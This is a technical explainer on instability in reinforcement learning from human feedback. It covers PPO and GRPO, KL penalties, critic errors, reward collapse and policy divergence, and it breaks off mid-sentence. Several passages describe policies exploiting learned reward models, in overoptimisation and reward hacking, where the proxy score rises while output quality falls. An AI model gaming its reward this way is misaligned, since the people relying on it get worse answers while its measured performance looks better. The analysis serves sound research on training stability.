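# Instability in early reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how staged training reduces it

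## How RLHF works and what counts as instability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments about which of several outputs is better. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as making a joke funny. Paul Christiano and colleagues made it popular in 2017 by using it to train simulated robots and systems that play Atari games. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, an early large language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They needed only 5,000 human comparisons to train the model to continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The method became famous through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it.

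RLHF also has a reputation for going wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a paper from Fudan University and ByteDance (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), reports that such training often ends in "repeated failure". The reward may fall sharply partway through a run, or rise while the answers get worse. Some remedies split the training into stages, each with its own data, objective or starting model. Each failure starts in a particular part of RLHF, so understanding why stages might help requires knowing what those parts are.

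### The pipeline

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe as three steps. The recipe starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of web text.

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of rambling on from it.
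2. People compare answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to give any answer a score.
3. The fine-tuned model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model in training is now the "policy", meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

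InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made this recipe standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. These numbers are small by current standards. According to Lambert, the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, which combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct. The two methods use much of the same machinery, but RLHF gets its score from a learned model of people's preferences, which can misjudge some responses in ways that an answer key would not.

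### From comparisons to a score

People are bad at giving consistent marks out of ten, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they tried, and so RLHF asks for choices. Something then has to turn choices into numbers. The usual tool, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, explain, is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

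$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the recorded pairs.

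The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result, and a reward of 3.0 has no meaning on its own. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's answers.

The reward model's scores are estimates of human judgment, and they are sometimes poor. Zheng and colleagues looked for the test cases where their reward model's scores differed most from the human labellers' preferences. In one, a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. The labellers preferred an answer that asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that confidently described kleicha as a kind of porridge.

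The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on, which approximates human judgment, known as the gold reward. In the notation of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the aim is to maximise the expected true reward $R^*$, but training maximises the expected value of a learned reward $R_\theta$. Measuring the gold reward throughout a run would require a lot of paid labelling, so many experiments use a large reward model in place of people. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits this set-up to Gao and colleagues (2023).

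Human judgments are an imperfect gold standard. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Their summarising model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that this was because labellers were checking for copied text, which is quick to do, rather than because the summaries were that good.

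### The penalised reward

A policy trained only to maximize the reward model's score would soon produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the scores for such text mean little. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Two of the policy's continuations of the same story opened with "These These These sound flowed instantly".

The standard safeguard is a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model that reinforcement learning started from:

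$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The fraction compares the answer's probability under the policy $\pi$ with its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the reference model.

Depending on $\beta$, the penalty can reverse the reward model's ranking of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 3.0. The policy is about 150 times likelier than the reference model to write A. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the deduction is 0.5 and A's penalised reward is 1.5. The policy has moved much further from the reference model to produce B, and the logarithm of the probability ratio is 20. The deduction is therefore 2.0 and B's penalised reward is 1.0, which is lower than A's. If $\beta$ is 0.03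 instead, the deductions shrink to 0.15 and 0.6, and B has the higher penalised reward, 2.4 against 1.85. Both values of $\beta$ are realistic, since Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is the logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is the usual measure of how far training has moved the model, and its unit is the nat. For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats, at which a typical answer is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The answers were 24 tokens long, so this is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

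The penalty lowers the policy's score for moving away from the reference model, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move. The policy that maximises the penalised reward exactly is $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, again about 22,000. So if the reward model overrates some odd answer by a point or two, the penalty alone will not keep the policy away from it. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, and where they stop varies. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during the run, raising it when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowering it when the policy was too close.

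Some recent recipes omit the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and Lambert links this trend to the move to verifiable rewards.

### PPO and its four models

The last component is the algorithm that updates the policy. Chaudhari and colleagues describe text generation as a chain of decisions. At each step, the model picks the next token from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000, based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. The reward model scores only the complete answer, so a 300-token answer gets one number for 300 decisions, and the algorithm has to work out which of them contributed to the score.

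Most early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. According to a statistical survey that happens to share its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), PPO became dominant because it could use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifted. It is expensive, because it keeps four large models in play:

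- The policy writes the answers, and training updates it.
- The reference model supplies the probabilities for the penalty, and stays frozen.
- The reward model scores finished answers, and usually stays frozen too.
- The critic, or value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Training updates it alongside the policy, by shrinking the squared difference between its predictions and what the policy actually received.

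PPO uses a critic because a raw score is a poor guide to what to change. If the critic predicts a score of 1.2 and the answer earns 1.5, the difference, +0.3, is the advantage, and PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely. If the critic had predicted 2.0, the advantage would be −0.5 and PPO would make those tokens less likely. Real implementations compute the advantage token by token, blending the critic's predictions with the observed reward. These updates therefore depend on the critic's predictions being roughly right, but at the start of a run it has not yet been trained to make them. Zheng and colleagues initialized their critic as a copy of the reward model.

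PPO collects a batch of answers and then takes several update steps on it. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the batch, so the algorithm tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the old one. It then maximises the average, over all tokens, of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

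where $A_t$ is the advantage and the clip function cuts the ratio off at the two limits. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the cases one by one, and numbers make them easier to follow. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. For a token with advantage +0.3, the objective rises with the ratio until the ratio reaches 1.2, where it is worth 0.36. Beyond that it is flat, so nothing is gained by making the token likelier still. For a token with advantage −0.5 it goes flat once the ratio drops below 0.8. If such a bad token has somehow become more likely, say with a ratio of 1.5, the clip does not apply and the full correction goes through.

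The clip and the KL penalty both restrain changes to the policy, but relative to different models. The clip discourages large moves away from the model that generated the latest batch, while the penalty grows with distance from the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run. With the clip alone, the policy could move far from where it began through many small updates, each within the limit.

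Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with a comparison among several answers sampled from the policy for the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer is assigned that same advantage.

### Two senses of "early"

Talk of instability in early RLHF can mean either of two things.

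"Early" RLHF can mean the first systems, built between 2017 and 2022, from Christiano's game-playing agents through fine-tuned GPT-2 to InstructGPT. Their builders used models that are tiny by present standards (the GPT-2 in Ziegler's main experiments had 774 million parameters) and worked out much of the technique as they went. A finding from that period may reflect the small models, or mistakes that later toolkits fixed.

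The other sense is the first phase of any run, in whatever year. The policy has just left its starting point and the critic is still poor. Zheng and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of their runs, a common precaution. They also noticed that answer length and perplexity shifted in the same way early in training under every variant of PPO they tried, and they suspected a bias in the reward model. (Perplexity measures how unsure the model is of each next token. Low perplexity means that it is close to certain.)

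These are separate matters. A run in 2026 still has a first phase, and a run in 2019 could fail in its last hour.

### Four failures

Practitioners use "instability" loosely, and under that one word they report at least four different things.

Reward collapse is a sudden and lasting fall in the measured reward. The term does not cover brief dips or runs that turn out badly by chance, as Ziegler and colleagues believed one of theirs did.

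Policy divergence is runaway growth in the policy's distance from the reference model, or from the model that generated the training data. Training is meant to produce some distance, so the sign of trouble is growth that does not level off.

Overoptimisation is the regime in which more training raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward.

Loss of variety means that the policy's answers become alike, whether it repeats itself on one prompt or uses the same template for every prompt.

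The table shows how they appear in the measurements. Entries marked with an asterisk are part of the definition. The others are tendencies, and individual runs will depart from them.

| Failure | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL divergence from the reference model | Length of answers | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward collapse | Falls suddenly and stays down* | Usually falls as well | Often jumps, but need not | Often changes abruptly, in either direction | Can go either way |
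| Policy divergence | May rise at first, then becomes erratic | Falls once the text stops making sense | Keeps growing, often faster and faster* | Erratic | Can go either way: noise or endless repetition |
| Overoptimisation | Keeps rising* | Rises, peaks and then falls* | Grows steadily | Often increases | Often shrinks |
| Loss of variety | Rises or holds steady | May hold steady on average | Rises, then may level off | Becomes uniform | Shrinks* |

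The gold reward column is the hardest to fill in during a real run because people (or a trusted substitute) must read the answers, but without it, overoptimisation can be mistaken for successful training.

The table's rows also overlap. In the "pattern collapse" that Zheng and colleagues saw in ordinary PPO, the proxy reward rose, but human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement. The answers grew longer, and their perplexity fell as the policy settled into fixed patterns. By the table's definitions, this is both overoptimisation and loss of variety. Despite the name, it is not reward collapse, because the reward never fell.

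### Why the training loss is no help

The training loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, is a less reliable guide in RLHF than in most machine learning, where a smooth fall shows that the model is at least fitting its data. In the runs just described, Zheng and colleagues saw the loss converge stably while the answers got worse, and they concluded that neither the loss nor the reward shows whether PPO is working.

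This follows from the formulas above. PPO's objective contains the advantage, which measures whether an answer did better than the critic predicted. The critic's predictions rise and fall with the quality of the policy's answers, and once they match it, the average advantage is near zero whether the answers are poor or excellent. In GRPO, the advantages within a group sum to zero, and every ratio equals 1 at the first update step on a new batch, so the clipped objective at that step is exactly zero regardless of answer quality.

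The critic's loss can mislead in a different way. It falls when rewards become easier to predict, as they do when the policy always gives the same answer. Also, unlike a supervised model, which is tested on a fixed set of examples, a policy generates its own data, so loss values from different points in a run refer to different tasks.

Zheng and colleagues found something similar one stage earlier, in reward model training. Their reward model reached nearly its full accuracy after 200 training steps, about a fifth of the way through. When they started PPO from that version, the results were unsatisfactory, although its accuracy on test comparisons was about the same as the fully trained model's. For PPO itself, they recommend watching the KL divergence, the perplexity and the length of the answers. These measures will reveal many bad runs, but they would probably not have revealed the one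 described next.

### A stable run that went wrong

While working on the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues reorganised their code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the policy to produce the text that people would rate lowest. They write that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two changes together still kept the policy close to natural language.

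That takes a moment to follow, because reversing both terms of the formula would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model, and gibberish would be the likely outcome. The behaviour they report fits a different arrangement, in which the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and left only the reward upside down:

$$-\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

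This objective rewards text that labellers rated low, but it is still well-behaved because it has a maximum and the penalty works as usual. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy quickly learned to write only that, even when the story's opening was innocent.

The paper prints no training curves for this run, so we can only infer from the output whether it was unstable. The output was fluent and consistent, and nothing suggests that the score the policy was actually maximising collapsed or that the KL divergence grew out of control. The answers did lose variety, at least in subject, but only because the policy had found what the objective rewarded. The nearest match in the table is overoptimisation, since the score rose as human approval fell, but it does not quite fit. An overoptimised policy gets better before it gets worse, so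 stopping in time yields a better model than the one training started from. In this run, every step moved the policy further from what people wanted, so the best available model was the one training started from.

I think most engineers would agree that the training process worked and the objective was wrong. A stable process can still produce a wrong result, and a method that only makes runs more stable would have led this one to the same bad result more reliably. The researchers were asleep while it happened and discovered the problem when training had finished. They suggested a remedy outside the algorithm, similar to the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, that would let any labeller who saw what the model was writing stop the run.

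## Reward collapse: a sudden, lasting fall in reward

A run heading for reward collapse often looks healthy at first. The average score of the policy's answers climbs for a while, then drops within a few updates and does not recover. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) report that by then the model suddenly refuses to respond or breaks off mid-sentence, and its average answer gets shorter. Their paper is mainly about abilities that language models lose during RLHF, and most of its experiments use OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. An appendix describes how hard it was to make PPO work.

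The researchers took the usual precautions, a KL penalty and preliminary fine-tuning on answers that people had preferred, but runs still failed, so they tried different settings. Batches of 2,048 and 128 answers both made training unstable, so they settled on 512. Lowering the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.3 towards 0.05 raised the final reward, as one would expect from a weaker penalty. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than it had at 0.05. They saw this pattern across more than 20 runs. Even with the final settings, they trained from three random seeds and kept the best model, so a published PPO result may be the best of several attempts.

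### How a wrong prediction spreads

The usual explanation for such a collapse starts with errors in the critic's predictions. Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt earn 2.0 on average, but the critic predicts 3.0. A good answer that scores 2.5 then has an advantage of −0.5, and a weak one that scores 1.5 has an advantage of −1.5. PPO makes both less likely. Because probabilities must add up to one, the probability these answers lose goes to other text, which the reward model has not scored in this batch. If the critic predicts 1.0 instead, both advantages are positive, and PPO reinforces the weak answer along with the good one.

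An error of this kind may do little harm if it is the same for every answer to the prompt, because it then cancels out over enough samples and only adds noise to the updates. But PPO uses limited batches and takes several steps on each. The critic's errors also usually vary from token to token, and errors that vary this way do not cancel.

How much those token-level errors matter depends on $\lambda$, which controls how PPO blends the critic's predictions with the observed reward. At $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. At lower values, the final reward's weight shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ for each token of distance from the reward. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a distance of 100 tokens, the weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Nearly all of that token's advantage then comes from the critic's predictions, and if those are wrong,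 the advantage can easily have the wrong sign.

The policy now shifts towards worse answers. Because the critic learned from the earlier answers, its predictions for the new ones are even less accurate. This makes the next advantage estimates less accurate too, so the next update does more damage. In a healthy run, the critic catches up by training on every batch. On this account, reward collapses when the policy changes faster than the critic can follow. This also explains why the fall lasts, because a policy that rarely writes good answers produces batches with few good answers to reinforce.

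### Evidence about the critic

Lin and colleagues checked the logs of their failed runs and found that the critic's loss had risen sharply before the collapse or at the same time. They tried a higher learning rate for the critic, a lower one, and one that changed every ten batches. None made a significant difference.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint did help. The method came from the training of PaLM, a Google language model, whose engineers used it whenever the loss spiked. Lin and colleagues saved their models at every iteration. After a collapse, they returned to the policy from three iterations before the failure, replaced the critic with a fresh one, and trained the new critic alone for one iteration before they resumed training the policy. The restarted runs still collapsed easily, after 10 to 20 iterations, but they reached a much higher reward.

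This suggests that the critic was the cause, but doesn't show it. The critic's loss would also have risen if the policy had gone wrong first, because the critic would have faced unfamiliar answers. The restart also replaced the critic and gave the policy a second attempt from an earlier point. Nobody separated these two effects by restoring the earlier policy while keeping the old critic.

Stronger evidence comes from work on long chains of thought, where a model writes out lengthy reasoning before its final answer. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces a collapse in answer length to how the critic is initialized. Many implementations start the critic as a copy of the reward model, as Zheng and colleagues did. But a reward model learns to score only finished answers. It tends to give unfinished answers low scores, and the earlier an answer is cut off, the lower the score.

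Suppose an answer earns 1.0, the normal reward for such answers, so no token needs adjusting. A critic copied from the reward model might predict 0.2 near the beginning, 0.6 halfway through and 1.0 at the end. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are +0.8, +0.4 and 0, so training reinforces the early tokens regardless of what they are. The paper attributes the shrinking answers to this link between a token's position and its advantage. One way to picture this is that an answer that stops early and is still passable earns far more than the critic predicted at that point.

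Such a critic improves slowly because the same $\lambda$ usually sets its training targets too. At 0.95, the target for an early token in a long answer consists almost entirely of the critic's existing predictions. *VAPO* (2025), which reports the same bias and collapsed lengths under plain PPO, therefore uses $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages and $\lambda = 1.0$ for the critic's targets. The final reward then counts in full toward every token's target. Both papers also train the critic before the first policy update.

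These remedies change the critic directly, so they are better evidence of cause than a loss curve. However, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* used rewards from an automatic verifier and far longer answers than most early RLHF. The bias should also occur in RLHF, since it comes from starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which is often done there. It is less clear whether the bias is large enough to ruin a run with answers of a few hundred tokens. Lin and colleagues also saw answers get shorter, but they report no token-by-token predictions that would show the same bias.

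### Uneven reward scales

Even an accurate critic has difficulty predicting scores that vary widely between prompts. Reward models learn only from score gaps between responses to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts need not be comparable. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, an account of their experience at the Russian company SaluteDevices, give an extreme example in which a very good answer to one request may score 1 while a mediocre answer to another scores 100. The size of the score gaps need not be comparable across prompts either.

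In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) at Tencent used preference data covering 61 types of task. They found that their reward model's scores for programming were distributed very differently from its scores for question answering. They warn that a policy could start answering ordinary questions in the style of its programming answers, because that style is associated with higher scores.

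A weak critic makes this worse. Suppose programming answers average a reward of 3.0 and factual answers 0.5, and the critic has not yet learned to distinguish them, so it predicts 1.75 for both. A typical programming answer then gets an advantage of +1.25 and a typical factual answer gets −1.25, even though both are average for their kind. GRPO avoids this error by comparing only answers to the same prompt.

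As a remedy, Peng and colleagues replaced the ordinary reward model with an "advantage model", which scores an answer by how far it exceeds the reward expected for that prompt. Two extra terms in the loss discourage it from scoring a preferred answer above 2.5 or a rejected one below −2.5. On their own data, it ranked pairs about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (75.3% against 74.8%), and its calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, was lower (3.83 against 5.35).

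They then trained a 176-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 100 steps against each scorer, and used GPT-4 to compare each resulting policy with the model before reinforcement learning. On 1,704 examples held out from the supervised fine-tuning data, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model won 17% of comparisons and lost 29%. The policy trained on the advantage model won 10%, lost 8% and tied the rest.

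The paper fairly presents this as a gain in stability, but the failure prevented here was overoptimisation, not reward collapse. The ordinary reward model's scores kept rising while GPT-4's verdicts on the policy's outputs got worse. The reward model also had only 7 billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth of the policy's size, which may have made it easier to exploit. The experiment shows that uneven scales can accompany bad training and that evening them out can help, but not that uneven scales make the measured reward fall.

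### What normalisation costs

The more common fix is to normalise the reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues did this once, before training, which sets the overall scale but doesn't remove the differences between prompts. Later implementations normalise continually.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. Suppose one batch has rewards of 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01, and another has rewards of 0, 2 and 4. After normalisation, both become −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The gaps in the second batch are large enough that they probably reflect real differences in quality. Those in the first may be only noise in the reward model, yet they now affect the policy just as strongly. Subtracting the mean without dividing would preserve the difference in gap size, but the prompts with the widest spread of scores would then dominate every update.

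When Kutalev and Markoff normalised the reward model's scores with a moving mean and standard deviation, training of their language models often diverged suddenly. A moving average worked no better for Peng and colleagues. Kutalev and Markoff had much better results when they normalised the advantages within each batch, as popular software packages do. This kept the size of the updates roughly constant, so they could find settings that kept training stable for a long time.

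Later, when the scores stopped improving, the updates should have become smaller because there was little left to learn. Normalisation kept them at full size, their direction became what the two researchers call "chaotic", and the model slowly got worse. The researchers suggest stopping early or lowering the learning rate once the score has risen substantially. They also monitored the model's results on standard tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge for signs of damage.

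Their explanation fits the arithmetic, but they base it on experience and publish no controlled comparison. The decline they describe was also gradual, whereas reward collapse is sudden. An experiment with GRPO shows the role of normalisation more clearly, in a run where reward does drop suddenly.

### Collapse without a critic

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to make a reasoning model use fewer words. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with GRPO for 1,200 steps, sampling 16 answers per problem. The verifiable reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a smaller reward for correct formatting. They also gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity and, in some runs, gave wrong answers a penalty that depended on length. They call the weight of this penalty $\beta$ (unrelated to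 the KL penalty's $\beta$).

Unlike most work on collapse, the paper defines it numerically. A run has collapsed if its average reasoning length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on the MATH-500 test, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 consecutive steps. The length threshold suits this experiment but would make less sense elsewhere, since a collapsed chatbot can produce long nonsense. The threshold is also hard to check against the paper's main table, which lists total tokens rather than reasoning tokens and shows every collapsed run above 500.

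Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens. The runs with the brevity bonus went as follows.

| Penalty weight for wrong answers | Best accuracy in training | First check at least 5 points below the best | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Tokens at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first seed) | 88.6% | None | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0 (second seed) | 87.8% | Step 600 | 59.6% | 591 |
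| 0.01 | 89.2% | Step 600 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | Step 800 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 88.2% | Step 800 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Every run that penalised wrong answers collapsed, even when the penalty's weight was 0.01. In the wider study, which included methods from other papers, all eight that put a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed. Lee and colleagues conclude that such penalties are a primary cause of collapse.

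The second seed in the table complicates this, because it had no penalty on wrong answers and still collapsed as early as any. Like every other run in the table, it had the brevity bonus, which also put pressure on length. If the bonus alone makes about half of all runs collapse, as one failure in two might suggest, three collapses out of three would not be very surprising. A run rewarded only for accuracy, with no length terms, stayed stable. The seed that survived still got worse on OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems, where its accuracy fell from 55.3% before training to 33.2%.

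The proposed mechanism also needs correcting, because the advantages are bounded. Lee and colleagues consider two wrong answers of different lengths, whose rewards differ only through the penalty. They argue that as the lengths converge, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages grow without limit. But the standard deviation of two rewards is exactly half the gap between them, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. In a group of 16, they cannot exceed 4.

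The calculation does show that the size of the penalty cancels out. In a group where every answer is wrong, a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 0.3, and a difference of one token counts for as much as a difference of a thousand. That would explain why a tiny penalty is dangerous. However, the formula printed for the runs in the table deducts more from a short wrong answer than from a long one, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. This may be a misprint. Another method, which subtracts 0.3 times the relative length from every answer's reward, does penalise long wrong answers, and it also collapsed.

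The brevity bonus has the same problem. A model that solves 88% of its problems will produce many groups in which all 16 answers are correct. Rewards within these groups differ only by the brevity bonus, and normalisation scales up those differences, which are at most 0.3, to the size that differences in correctness would have. On easy problems the policy therefore learns only to write shorter answers, and it can start doing the same on problems that need longer ones.

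Shorter but less accurate answers lowered the reward under the run's own scoring rule. A rough calculation from the second seed's test results, leaving out the formatting reward, puts its average reward at about 1.05 at step 400 and 0.76 at step 1,200, because the extra brevity added much less reward than the lost accuracy removed. The policy got worse at the objective it was being trained on, which distinguishes reward collapse from overoptimisation.

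The clearest lesson for human feedback is that reward can collapse even without a critic, since GRPO has none. The length penalty is less relevant because people tend to prefer longer answers. In Kutalev and Markoff's data, the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the type of task. A learned reward is therefore more likely to encourage padded answers than empty ones.

Normalisation may be a greater problem with human feedback than with an answer key. When all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and there is no length term, an answer key gives them the same score, so the advantages are zero and the group has no effect. A reward model almost never gives two different answers the same score. Even if all 16 answers are equally good, their scores will differ by a few hundredths, and GRPO will turn these small differences into full-sized advantages. Random errors would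 then make the updates noisier, while a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for lists, would steer the policy. Such a bias would probably raise the measured reward, so the likely result is overoptimisation. This is an inference from the formula. Lee and colleagues did not test it, and they worked with only one small model and at most two seeds per setting.

### Another meaning of "reward collapse"

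*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Ziang Song and colleagues, 2023) uses the same term for a fault in the reward model. Late in training, a reward model that learns from rankings of several answers can end up giving every prompt the same distribution of scores. This is inappropriate because a question with one right answer should produce high and low scores with little in between, whereas a request for a short story should produce a full range.

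This happens because the training objective depends on the order of the answers but not on the kind of prompt. Suppose people rank four answers, the scores must lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is the usual $-\log\sigma$ of the score gap, summed over all six pairs. The loss is lowest when the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. A network flexible enough to fit every ranking perfectly will give those four scores for both the factual question and the story.

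Song and colleagues propose making the objective depend on the prompt. If the loss for the story used the logarithm of the gap, without the sigmoid, the best scores would be 1, 0.72, 0.28 and 0, which is much closer to an even spread. The factual question could keep the original loss. In their experiments, prompt-dependent objectives significantly reduced the problem.

Song and colleagues found identical score distributions across prompts, whereas Peng and colleagues found very different ones. Both findings can hold because Song and colleagues' result describes the limit in which scores are bounded and the network fits its training data completely. Peng and colleagues trained their reward models for only one pass through the data, because the models overfitted after that, and did not bound the ordinary model's scores. A reward model that assigns every prompt the same score distribution would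 give the policy poor guidance about how much better one story is than another, but the measured reward could still rise during reinforcement learning.

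## Policy divergence: updates that grow out of control

Policy divergence is runaway growth in the policy's distance from either the reference model or the sampling policy, the slightly older version that generated the current batch of answers. The distance from the reference model normally grows somewhat during a run. The distance from the sampling policy should stay small throughout, and it returns to about zero each time the current policy generates a new batch.

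PPO and GRPO use the sampling policy's answers to update the current policy. As the two policies drift apart, those answers become less relevant and the updates less accurate, which can speed up the drift. Most research on this feedback loop dates from 2025 and 2026 and used verifiable rewards, usually on mathematics problems.

### The importance ratio

If the sampling policy wrote a certain answer 10% of the time and the current policy would write it 20% of the time, the answer appears in the batch half as often as it would under the current policy. Counting it twice corrects this. That weight of 2 is the importance ratio, the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy.

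An answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound. If every token becomes 1% more likely, a 24-token answer has a ratio of $1.01^{24}$, or about 1.27. A 1,000-token answer has a ratio of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and with a weight that large it could outweigh the rest of the batch.

PPO and GRPO therefore weight each token by its own ratio only. This keeps the weights moderate, but it ignores how likely the current policy is to write the text that leads up to the token. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how wrong the resulting estimate of improvement can be. Their worst-case error is

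$$2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\, D^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $\xi$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and $D$ is the largest share of probability that has moved between next tokens at any point in the answer. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $D$ is 0.01, the error is at most 0.11 for 24 tokens but about 200 for 1,000 tokens. Since the true improvement can never exceed 2, the guarantee for the long answer is empty. Their other bound, which is tighter for long answers, still allows an error of 40 if every position has shifted by 1%. A run with long answers may still go well, but the theory behind PPO no longer promises that it will.

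### Gaps in the clip

PPO clips each token's probability ratio separately, typically when it leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio in the example above is only 1.01 per token, so clipping would never take effect, even though the whole answer has become 21,000 times as likely.

A token's ratio is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If another token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808 and PPO doesn't clip it, although 19% of the probability has moved. The policy's actual change at a given point is half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the sampling policy. PPO checks only the one token that was sampled, which *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes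 as a "noisy single-sample proxy".

The clip also doesn't bring a token's ratio back into range once it has left. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that the clip only switches off the token's gradient when the ratio has left the range in the direction training was pushing it. Because all tokens share the same network weights, updates meant for other tokens can still move that ratio further out.

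A token with a negative advantage has no upper limit on its ratio. Its gradient is proportional to the ratio times the advantage, so a ratio of 1,000 makes the gradient 1,000 times its normal size. Some toolkits add a limit. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, drop such tokens once the ratio passes 3, the setting in the verl toolkit.

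### A penalty that adjusts slowly

Slow drift away from the reference model is the KL penalty's job. When Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during a run, they steered towards a target KL divergence with this rule:

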